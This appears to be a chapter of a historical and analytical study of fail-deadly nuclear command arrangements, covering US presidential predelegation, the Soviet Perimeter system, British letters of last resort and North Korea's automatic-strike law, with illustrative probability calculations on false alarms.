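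Officials then spent more than two years writing detailed instructions, and Eisenhower kept tightening the wording. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the heads of SAC and of the European and Atlantic commands among those who received authority. In June 1958 Eisenhower said that giving authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

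The version for SAC's commander survives in part as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The president was to order any retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States, unless immediate communication between him and the Defense Department had become impossible. SAC's commander needed confirmation, through procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack had occurred, and he had to be unable to reach the Joint Chiefs. His authority lasted only until he could communicate with the president or a successor. Censors have removed the words stating what he could do once both conditions were met.

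Requiring a confirmed attack compensates for the weakness of silence as evidence, because a broken telephone line alone could not transfer the president's authority. Restored contact was a weaker safeguard for missiles than for bombers, since a president who reappeared ten minutes after a missile launch could not recall the missiles. Parallel instructions in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told that commander to warn his manned forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

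President Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, set out its four cases in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964):

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | None if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Defensive, against military targets in the air or at sea |
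| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Defensive, against military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the US | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | Against the hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

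In the first two cases, a commander with a working telephone could act without calling first if the call would take too long. Bundy traced that latitude to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces.

The government was not always precise about who came after the president. At a briefing in March 1964, Johnson's military aide noted that if commanders could not reach the president, power went to the vice president or, if there was none, to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara. There was no vice president at the time, and Burr (2012) points out in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. A commander following the aide's notes could have obeyed McNamara while the lawful president was trying to reach that commander.

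### The orders that Johnson changed

On 14 October 1968 Clark Clifford, by then secretary of defense, told Johnson that the existing orders prescribed a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack while the president was dead or missing. The White House's *Notes of the Meeting with Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford* (1968) record his proposals to let commanders answer a small or accidental attack with a limited response against whichever country was responsible, and a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

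Clifford's description differs from Bundy's. In 1964 Bundy named only the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation, and he excluded Soviet territory from the response to an attack on American forces abroad. The orders may have changed between the two short summaries, or one summary may have left something out. Censors still withhold much of the underlying text. Burr follows the 1968 notes and describes a nearly automatic full strike even after a conventional or accidental attack, a stronger claim than Bundy's summary supports.

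### An American doomsday machine?

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, argued that the United States had its own version of the Soviet machine for automatic retaliation, with "less technical gadgetry" and more people authorised to launch. Both arrangements took effect under similar conditions, when contact with national leaders had failed and there were signs of nuclear explosions at home. Blair (2014) later emphasised that American presidents gave conditional launch authority to generals and admirals, whereas Soviet leaders found such delegation abhorrent and automated retaliation instead.

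The American conditions resemble a fail-deadly trigger, but meeting them only gave another person the authority to order a launch. The missiles would stay in their silos unless he gave that order. He could doubt the report of an attack, keep trying to reach Washington or decide that retaliation was pointless.

How much that difference mattered depends on how free the commander was to hold back. The Joint Chiefs' memorandum said the president had "authorized" commanders to use nuclear weapons, which suggests a choice. Clifford said in 1968 that a full response "was ordered". A general who believed he had to launch everything once two conditions were met would have acted much like a machine, although he could still have disobeyed. Blair's comparison is therefore stronger for the orders Clifford described than for the revised ones, which left more to the commander's judgment.

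A commander with authority to launch also needed the codes. A former launch officer writes in Gizmodo's *In Nuclear Silos, Death Wears a Snuggie* that crews enable their missiles with unlock codes provided by the president. If only the president could supply them, a general could not use his authority after a decapitation strike. But Blair maintained that the military itself held all the codes needed to order an all-out strategic attack. The 1968 instructions also passed authority to others if the most important commanders were unavailable. If Blair was right about the codes, an officer in an aircraft could have received the authority and launched the surviving missiles without hearing from any civilian.

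The more substitutes there are, the greater the risk that one of them will wrongly order a launch. Suppose each commander with launch authority has a 50% chance of surviving a first strike and, in a grave crisis, a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that his conditions for launching are met. With one commander, there is a 50% chance that nobody survives to order retaliation. With seven, that chance falls below 1%, but the chance that at least one makes the mistake rises to nearly 7%. These figures assume that the commanders survive and err independently, although a single false report could mislead several of them at once.

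The public does not know whether any such authority still exists. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), the official position is that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, with a chain of succession if he is incapacitated. When the Eisenhower papers came out in 1998, the White House would not comment, but other sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of pre-delegation remained (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

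The existence of Eisenhower's instructions did not become public until the early 1980s. Until then, they could have helped the United States retaliate after a decapitation strike, but they could deter a Soviet planner from attempting one only if he guessed they existed or learned of them from a spy.

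## The Soviet Perimeter system and how far it was automatic

An attack on Moscow might have left nobody to order the launch of Soviet missiles. The United States faced the same problem, and American presidents responded by giving generals launch authority in advance. The Soviet Union instead built Perimeter, the best-known fail-deadly default, to get a launch order to the missiles after the high command had died. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. After that, if the General Staff went silent and there were nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, Perimeter could set off an all-out attack. People who worked on Soviet forces disagree about whether a person had to take the last step before launch.

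Much of the evidence comes from John Hines, a former American army officer and government analyst. From about 1990 he interviewed retired Soviet generals, officials and weapons designers for BDM, a Pentagon contractor. The interview records appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), and Hines assessed them in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995).

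### Why the General Staff wanted it

General Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the General Staff's secret manual on strategy, recalled in an interview recorded by Hines and colleagues that the Soviet military first tried to prevent unauthorized missile launches. It then turned to what he called "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch when the leaders wanted one.

The first estimates of how many missiles the country could launch after a full-scale attack were low. Aleksei Kalashnikov chaired the science and technology committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles. According to Hines, Kalashnikov calculated that only 2% could be launched, while the service's research institute estimated 10%. Only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. Danilevich said planners thought a tenth of the original nuclear force could do unacceptable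 damage. The institute's estimate only just reached that level, and Kalashnikov's was far below it.

Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Leonid Brezhnev and his successors also feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes. The Pershing II missiles that the United States deployed in Europe in the 1980s increased that fear. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, reasoned that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. He called the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period", when his department kept someone on duty every night. General Gelii Batenin, who worked in the General Staff, could not recall a tenser time since the Cuban crisis of 1962. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, denied to Hines and colleagues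 that the General Staff had thought war was imminent.

Leaders who did not trust their forces to survive an attack could launch as soon as they detected one. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who was responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, described the timetable to Hines and colleagues. Satellites would detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviet side would not treat the attack as confirmed until radar had tracked them, about 14 minutes before impact. Sending the order took 13 seconds, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders took 10 minutes to decide, they would have had less than three minutes to spare. Missiles fired from closer range might have left them no time.

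A 1972 exercise suggests how hard it would have been for a Soviet leader to order a retaliatory strike. Officers told Brezhnev that a simulated American attack had killed 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked him to push a button to order the reply. He trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise, according to Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

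### From the war room to the silos

Blair published a detailed account of the sequence in 1993. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed key details.

In a crisis, the General Staff would switch Perimeter from a fail-safe default to a fail-deadly one by sending a message from its war room to a special radio station. The station was in the Moscow military district, probably in a bunker 40 miles from the war room. The message carried part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff held back to keep lower ranks from launching missiles on their own. Until it arrived, the station could not form a valid order, so a loss of contact in peacetime would have done nothing.

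Devices at the station could detect a loss of communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby. If they detected both, the equipment formed a launch order, including unlock codes, and sent it through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites up to 600 miles away. Command rockets at those sites, in silos or on mobile launchers, recorded the order and launched automatically. For about half an hour they flew over the Soviet missile fields and broadcast the order by radio, which would work even if the attack had cut every cable on the ground. Even if their crews were dead, the missiles below could then launch, because the crews did not need to do anything.

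Kataev told Hines of a different arrangement, in which each command rocket carried the launch order for a nearby cluster of missiles. The rocket's silo was much stronger than those of the missiles. Leaders could fire the rockets directly if an attack left too little time for normal procedures. They could also release a block at the centre, after which sensors linked to each rocket would fire it if they detected the light, ground shock, radiation or change in air density from a nuclear strike.

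Kataev did not mention a check for broken communications. Such a check would have let a General Staff that survived the first explosions prevent a launch by staying in contact. Without the check, leaders who had released the block would have had to restore it before the first warhead landed, or the explosions alone would have triggered retaliation.

### The two launches of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984 a Soviet missile took off from the Kapustin Yar test site. About 40 minutes later an SS-18, one of the largest Soviet intercontinental missiles, left an underground silo in Kazakhstan. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) reports that Western satellites monitored the launches, which seemed ordinary at the time.

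Blair later reconstructed what happened. The General Staff sent its activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow. The station sent the launch order to Kapustin Yar, where an SS-20 missile fitted out as a command rocket launched automatically. Once the rocket had climbed into radio range of Kazakhstan, it relayed the order to the SS-18, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

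The exercise is good evidence that a command rocket could make a distant missile launch, but weaker evidence about the trigger. Blair does not say whether anyone simulated nuclear explosions or cut the line to the General Staff, or what the people at the radio station did before the order went out. The launch of one missile is also little evidence of whether hundreds would have received the signal in a nuclear war.

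Accounts differ on when Perimeter entered service. Hines thinks the command rockets were probably in place by the mid to late 1970s. Raz (2009), in a radio interview, dates the system to 1984, and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* gives 1985. These dates may refer to different stages, with the rockets coming first and the complete system later.

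### Who had to act before the order went out

According to Blair, a small team at the radio station had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest of the system was automatic. He does not say what the procedures were or whether the team was free to refuse.

In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson describes a system that left a human crew to decide whether to launch. If the communications line went dead, Perimeter transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. One of Thompson's main sources was Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who had worked on Perimeter. According to a passage quoted in a blog post, *The Doomsday Machine* (2009), this transfer bypassed the normal layers of command. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* puts three duty officers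 in the bunker, deep beneath the Ural Mountains.

On this description, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation that gave launch authority to whoever was on shift instead of a few chosen commanders.

The two accounts are similar. If the order could not go out until the team had carried out its procedures, the team could have stopped it by doing nothing. The accounts differ on whether the team was allowed to judge if the attack was real. An officer instructed to complete the steps whenever the conditions are met might still disobey, but he has not been asked to make that judgment.

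Four of the men Hines interviewed also discussed a fully automatic trigger. They called it the Dead Hand, a name other writers use for the whole Perimeter system.

| Witness and date | Position | What he said of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, December 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces | It existed, but leaders would switch it on only in a crisis |
| Danilevich, December 1992 | Former General Staff adviser on strategy | The military rejected the idea as too dangerous |
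| Kataev, June 1993 | Former Central Committee official | It was one of two ways to launch the command rockets |
| Surikov, September 1993 | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | He designed it, but Akhromeev turned it down |

Korobushin's claim was the strongest. Hines had asked him about a 1980 American directive that suggested early attacks on the Soviet leadership. Korobushin replied that such attacks would have been futile, because a system already in place would launch every remaining missile without anyone needing to push a button, even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. Hines remembered that Korobushin disclosed this angrily and somewhat spontaneously.

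Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the sensors and the trigger. He said his director and the party secretary for military industry approved the design, but Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin, and nobody built it. Surikov or Korobushin may have been wrong, or Korobushin may have opposed Surikov's design and later known of another. Korobushin also had a reason to exaggerate, since he was telling an American that an attack on Moscow could never have succeeded.

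Hines inferred that Akhromeev made his decision after becoming chief of the General Staff on 6 September 1984. The test took place that November. If Surikov was right, the test may have used the command rockets without Surikov's trigger, or it may have come shortly before Akhromeev rejected the trigger.

Danilevich first described a rocket that took off after seismic readings had confirmed a massive strike, then gave the signal for "automatic use" of the remaining weapons. Hines pointed out that somebody had to push a button to launch the equivalent American rocket. Danilevich agreed, and said the rocket then sent its signal automatically. Later he called automation "a dangerous business" that could start a war by accident, and said the military had dropped the idea. These answers, given within a few minutes, seem contradictory unless "automatic" referred to the broadcast and not to the decision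 to launch the rocket.

Kataev's testimony is weaker evidence than it seems. Hines and his colleagues tried to question people separately so that witnesses would not influence one another, but Korobushin's interview took place in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. His similar account six months later is therefore not independent confirmation. When Kataev said that the system was "definitely operational by the early 1980s", he was answering a question about the command rockets, not the trigger.

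The witnesses also had different kinds of knowledge. General Iurii Kirshin, a military historian who had served in the General Staff, told Hines that Korobushin understood the technology but would not necessarily have known the wider plans behind his orders. Kirshin thought Danilevich was among the best informed on strategy, but that does not make Danilevich the better witness on whether engineers had connected a sensor to a rocket.

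Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command rockets. He thought the automatic trigger had reached the design stage and possibly the prototype stage, but found no clear evidence that it ever entered service. Blair and Thompson, working from different interviews more than 15 years apart, both describe people in the launch chain, which supports his caution. The evidence therefore best supports a version of Perimeter in which machines monitored the signs of attack and carried the order, but a small crew had to act in between. How much freedom the crew had remains unknown.

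### What explosion sensors add to silence

On the earlier figures for one link in quiet times, attacks would silence the link for 0.9 days in a million and faults would silence it for about 1,000. The probability q that the controller would want an attack during a silence was therefore only about 0.0009.

Suppose the station also has explosion sensors, which detect 95% of attacks and give a false reading on one day in a million. If their errors are unrelated to faults in the link, attacks produce both signs on 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 days, and faults produce both on 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 days. Then q = 0.855/0.856, or about 0.999, which is above the 0.99 threshold in the earlier example.

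If one in 100 outages caused by faults also trips the sensors, faults produce both signs on 10 days instead of 0.001, and q falls to 0.855/10.855, or about 0.08. The sensors detect attacks as well as before, but more than nine in ten launches would now be mistaken.

An earthquake, for example, can cause such a shared fault by breaking a buried cable and shaking a seismic sensor. In the single station that Blair described, the devices that monitor the line might share a room and a power supply with those that detect explosions, so one electrical fault could affect both. To keep q above 0.99 in quiet times, the sensors would have to trip during fewer than one in about 116,000 innocent outages. With one outage every 1,000 days, engineers would have to wait more than 300,000 years to see that many, so they could not prove from peacetime operation that the system was safe enough.

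Using several kinds of sensor reduces false alarms only if the system requires them to agree. Suppose each of three sensors detects 98% of attacks and gives a false reading on one day in 1,000, and their errors are independent. If any one sensor can satisfy the system, false alarms occur on about three days in 1,000. If all three must agree, the rate falls to one day in a billion, and the system still detects 94% of attacks. Korobushin spoke of a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure, which suggests that the sensors had to agree. Kataev's list has "or" between the items, so one may have been enough.

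When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin answered that the system was not on. Keeping it off in peacetime prevents accidents during that time. It also limits the system's use to crises, when an attack is more likely and the same signs are therefore more likely to indicate a real one. The table shows the effect.

| Illustrative case | Chance of attack per day | q |
|---|---|---|
| Silence alone, quiet times | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0009 |
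| Silence and independent sensors, quiet times | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| Silence and sensors, 1 outage in 100 trips both, quiet times | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 |
| Same shared fault, severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 0.988 |
| Same shared fault, crisis less severe than leaders believe | 1 in 100,000 | 0.46 |

In a severe crisis, even the flawed system comes close to 0.99. But this result depends on the leaders judging correctly that the crisis is severe. If they are wrong, as in the last line, a launch is more likely than not to be a mistake. The system would also be switched on if an earthquake struck during a crisis.

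A human crew would help if it could recognise false alarms. Suppose it refuses to launch in half of false alarms and, because it has the same doubts during a real attack, in a tenth of real attacks. In quiet times, with the shared fault, q, the probability that an alarm is real, rises only from 0.08 to 0.13. To raise it to 0.99, the crew would have to stop all but about one false alarm in 1,300. A crew in a sealed bunker that sees only the sensor readings has little evidence for telling a false alarm from an attack. It would do much better with another radio or permission to wait.

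Sensors also cannot show what the controller would have wanted. Slate asked whether an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Russia could set the system off. The sensors would have correctly detected the explosion, but an all-out attack on the United States would be a catastrophic mistake. A small American attack raises a similar problem, because a system that launched everything would leave Soviet leaders no choice about how to respond. Danilevich said that in exercises after 1980 the General Staff considered answering a limited strike with a limited reply. When Hines asked Kataev what the Politburo would have done after two or three nuclear strikes on remote bases, he said he did not know.

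### Giving leaders a reason to wait

Yarynich regarded Perimeter as a source of restraint. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Thompson, as quoted in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. A leader who saw incoming missiles on a screen could switch Perimeter on and wait, instead of having to launch within minutes or risk losing the chance to retaliate. If the warning was false, no warheads would explode and Perimeter would do nothing, but if the attack was real and he died, retaliation would still follow.

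A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let p be the probability that the warning is real, and s the chance that a reply still happens if the leader waits. Launching at once is wrong with probability 1 − p. Waiting costs the country its reply with probability p(1 − s). If the leader thinks the two errors equally bad, he should launch at once only when

p > 1/(2 − s).

Suppose a Soviet leader thinks that launching on a false warning would be as bad as failing to retaliate against a real attack. If waiting would leave him a 10% chance of retaliating, he should launch once he is about 53% sure that the warning is real. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90%, he should wait until he is about 91% sure. He would have to weigh the benefit of being able to wait against the risk that Perimeter itself launches by mistake.

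Thompson reports Yarynich's view that Perimeter served its purpose of relieving the pressure to launch early well in the tensest years of the Cold War. Other testimony gives little sign that it changed Soviet plans. Korobushin said that planners based all their calculations for building up the missile force on launching while the enemy's missiles were still in flight. Surikov said that well-informed leaders preferred to strike first in a crisis because they doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and reply. If Korobushin and Surikov were right, the pressure to launch early continued even though Perimeter may have been available.

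A state can also gain time without an automatic trigger. Danilevich pointed to mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could hardly destroy, and to a series of command centres, any of which could send the order. He thought better warning and faster missiles had also given leaders enough time to gather and decide together. These measures raise s, as Perimeter does, without letting a faulty sensor start a war.

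### Whom a secret system could deter

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owners keep it secret. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) borrows the complaint, which applies to both Perimeter and Eisenhower's secret instructions. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, when Thompson described the system to former CIA director James Woolsey, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

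The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation for the secrecy. Soviet officials were secretive by habit, and they worried that the Americans might find a way to disable the system. They had also built it partly to deter themselves from launching too soon, and for that purpose only Soviet leaders needed to know about it.

This answers the objection only in part. A secret Perimeter could still calm a Soviet leader who had received a warning of attack, but secrecy removed most of its power to deter an American first strike, the event that would trigger a real warning. The Soviet Union accepted the risk of an accidental launch while giving up much of the deterrence that could have justified it.

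Yarynich later wondered whether publicity could turn Perimeter into an ordinary deterrent. By 2009 the system had been public knowledge for more than 15 years, and Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place, though on lower alert. A rival who knows it exists still has to guess whether it works and is switched on. Describing it in enough detail to convince the rival might also reveal how to disable it or set it off.

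### The proposal for an American equivalent

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving a president less time to detect an attack, decide and respond. They suggested an automated response system that used artificial intelligence and followed decisions the president had made in advance.

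Their proposed system would have to act on warning alone, because it is meant to respond before the enemy's warheads land. Perimeter got most of its evidence by waiting for nuclear explosions, and the Soviet argument for restraint depended on that wait. The proposed system could make the kind of error the moon caused at the Thule radar in 1960, and no leader would have time to correct it.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He wanted the armed forces to use artificial intelligence widely, but not in nuclear command and control.

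Governments later made similar commitments. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a comparable statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

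Such wording would exclude a system that could launch on its own at any time, but it might not exclude Perimeter. A government could claim that a human made the decision by switching the system on, hours before any explosion. It could also claim that a human decided if a crew had orders to complete the procedure whenever the signs of attack appeared. A stricter promise would require a person to decide after the explosions, with the authority to refuse and an independent way to check what had happened.

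Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the system on 31 July 2025 during an online quarrel with President Donald Trump, warning how dangerous the "dead hand" could be while joking that it did not exist. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to Medvedev's statements. Medvedev did not indicate whether the system was on or what would trigger it, which an American president would need to know to avoid setting it off.

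## Instructions left behind: British submarines and North Korea's nuclear law

Perimeter depended on sensors and a small crew, while Britain and North Korea rely mainly on instructions a leader settles in advance for others to carry out. Each British prime minister writes secret letters to the country's nuclear-armed submarines, and the letters may tell them not to retaliate. North Korea has announced in a public law that it will strike automatically if an attack endangers its nuclear command system.

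### Four letters and a shredder

Britain has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea since 1969. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, one of his first tasks was to write the "letters of last resort", according to *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) in the Italian newspaper Il Post. The head of the armed forces and other officers bring the prime minister a set of drafts, which he may use or ignore. They also install a shredder, because they must destroy all unused drafts and notes. *Nowy premier Zjednoczonego Królestwa i listy ostateczne*, from the Polish defence website Portal Obronny, adds that the officers explain what a single Trident missile can do, and that the prime minister then writes alone.

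The prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each Vanguard-class submarine. Each submarine carries its letter in what a former commander described as a safe within a safe. After a change of prime minister, officials destroy the old letters unread. David Cameron, who took office in 2010, recalled last year that he had asked John Major, an earlier prime minister, how he had approached the task. Cameron's request suggests that the choice is personal, with no settled policy to follow.

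### What the letters may order

No crew has had to open a letter, and the exact wording has never become public. Few former prime ministers have revealed what they wrote, according to *Prvi zadatak novog britanskog premijera*, the Serbian broadcaster Pink's summary of a Sky News report. Il Post attributes its list of four main options to scholars, not to people who have written or read the letters.

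The options produce very different defaults, and they also differ in what happens if a crew wrongly concludes that the government is gone.

| Instruction in the letter | Kind of default | Result if the government is still alive |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | Fail-deadly | The submarine attacks against the government's wishes |
| Do not retaliate | Fail-safe | The submarine holds its fire until contact returns |
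| Place the submarine under an ally's command | Control passes to the ally | The ally can probably correct the mistake |
| Let the commander decide | Pre-delegation | The outcome depends on the commander's judgment |

Il Post gives the United States and Canada as examples of allies a letter might name, while Portal Obronny gives the United States and Australia.

Britain's default can therefore change with each prime minister, without any visible sign. Even the crew does not know the default until the commander opens the safe. A rival cannot rule out retaliation, so a prime minister who secretly forbids it loses little deterrence as long as nobody finds out.

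A prime minister who writes the letter on the first day in office cannot know who the attacker will be in a later war. Cameron served for six years, so a letter could be that old when a crew opens it. If it orders retaliation, the crew would have to work out whom to attack, perhaps with very little information. Leaving the decision to an ally or the commander avoids some of this problem, but the prime minister gives up control of the outcome.

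### How a crew decides that the government is gone

The letters apply only if a nuclear attack has killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to take nuclear decisions in his place. The government has never published the procedure for establishing this. A Vanguard submarine can transmit, but a signal could reveal its position, so the crew may do so only in an extreme emergency and cannot routinely contact London to check that it has survived.

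According to Portal Obronny, one check may be whether the submarine can still receive BBC Radio 4, a national speech station. A lasting absence of British broadcasts would be part of the evidence that the state had stopped functioning. The procedure is secret and this account is second-hand, so the real list of checks may be longer or different.

A public broadcast is useful evidence because it does not depend on the navy's transmitters. But a fault in the submarine's own receiving equipment could block both the broadcast and the navy's signals, as one telephone switch cut Strategic Air Command's supposedly separate lines in 1961. The crew has more time than the bomber crews had. A hidden submarine does not have to turn for home within hours or fire before enemy missiles arrive, so its commander can wait to see whether the signals return.

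The letters also imply that a crew already has everything it needs to launch, because a crew ordered to retaliate could not get a code from London if everyone in authority were dead. Any necessary code could be in the safe beside the letter, but it would still be on board. American submarine crews need a code from outside. By Narang's definition, Britain has delegated the ability to use its weapons even when the letter forbids their use. Simon Case, a former head of the British civil service, writes in *Britain's £50bn nuclear reckoning* (2026) that Britain's politicians and naval officers alone control the use of the deterrent, although it relies on American equipment.

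### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea's parliament adopted its law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022, replacing a shorter one from 2013. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, discusses the law's command provisions in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia Pacific Leadership Network. Article 3 gives Kim Jong Un sole command. It also creates a state nuclear forces command organisation, whose members he appoints, to assist him from the decision to the launch.

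Under the third clause of the article, if an enemy attack puts the command system "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The targets include the source of the attack and the enemy's command centre.

The clause can apply while Kim is alive and in contact with his forces, even if the attack is conventional or fails. A conventional missile aimed at a command bunker might be enough. A North Korean officer who followed the clause literally would act while his government was still under threat, whereas a British commander, as far as the public knows, waits for strong evidence that his government no longer exists.

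### Who or what would carry out the strike

Lee compared the clause to Perimeter but thought that reading it as delegation went too far. He expected North Korea to try to build a similar system in the long term, if its technology allowed. His comparison is therefore not evidence that North Korea had such a system in 2022.

*Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, offers a different reading. The analysts thought "automatic" probably meant an order that Kim had prepared or recorded in advance, for commanders to receive if he feared an attack was about to remove him. People would still pass on the order and fire the missiles, but the analysts did not think the surviving leaders were meant to review the plan. The North Korean rule would then resemble a British letter that orders retaliation, except that its contents are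 already public.

The analysts also suggested that Kim might store warheads and missiles separately, under different chains of command, so nobody could use them without permission. During a crisis he could have them assembled and tell the crews to await further orders. If he keeps them apart, an "immediate" strike would be impossible after a surprise attack in peacetime. The rule would then work only once Kim had prepared his forces, just as Perimeter worked only after Soviet leaders switched it on.

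There is little evidence about North Korea's command machinery. The Nautilus Institute's earlier study, *DPRK's NC3 System*, found it difficult to tell whether the country was still building a nuclear command system or had finished one. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, sees signs of progress in exercises that simulate nuclear strikes, which he thinks demonstrate skill in authenticating orders and handling weapons in wartime. Such exercises suggest that officers can recognise and carry out a launch order, but they do not show that any device could detect an attack on Kim and send the order without him. None of these analysts reports a North Korean test comparable to the Soviet launches of November 1984.

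### What changed in 2026

North Korea wrote its policy on nuclear forces into its constitution in September 2023 (DW, *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution*, 2023) and revised the constitution again in March 2026. South Korea released a copy in May, and North Korea itself published the text in November (Reddy, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*, 2026). The two versions largely match, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* confirms that the published text includes the new nuclear provision.

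Under Article 89, Kim commands the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top state body. He may delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation.

Some press reports went much further. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* claimed that the constitution now required an automatic strike if an enemy killed Kim. But the clause it quoted came from the nuclear forces law, and its wording was almost the same as in 2022. Article 89 of the constitution permits delegation but does not order a strike.

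Analysts disagree about how new the delegation is. In *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear authority. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that the constitutional article probably makes existing plans public, and traces them to the 2022 law. Yet the website's 2022 analysis found nothing in that law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor. The institute's view fits the published texts better, although Kim may have had unpublished plans for years.

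Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, concludes from the law and the constitution together that the head of the nuclear command could decide on retaliation under authority delegated by Kim. Park Won-gon, a South Korean professor quoted by Kwon (2026) in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, thinks a response could proceed automatically even if Kim could not decide. The published wording of Article 89 does not specify whether Kim must delegate before an attack, or whether the people who receive his authority may decide against a strike. If they may, this is pre-delegation, but if they must follow the 2022 plan, the default is fail-deadly even though people carry it out.

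Bulin links the changes to two events earlier in the year. American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January, and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, about three weeks before the revision. These events may have encouraged Kim to publicise the arrangement, but the 2022 law already contained the threat to retaliate for an attack on his command system.

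### The case that the rule deters decapitation

South Korea has announced plans to hit North Korean missile launchers and leaders with precision weapons. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that South Korea and the United States have also rehearsed attacks on the leadership in joint exercises. If only Kim can order a launch, killing him might save Seoul from nuclear attack. The 2022 clause is meant to remove that incentive. In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, North Korea specialist Ankit Panda explains that the country is telling its enemies it would retaliate even if they killed Kim or cut him off from his forces, including by cyberattack.

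The size of the arsenal makes the threat more credible because an attacker would struggle to destroy every weapon. Han cites estimates of about 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026. Delegating the authority to order retaliation could also make the threat more credible. The Institute for the Study of War points out that missile units hiding in remote areas may lose touch with the capital, and could then join in retaliation only if someone they could still reach had authority to order it.

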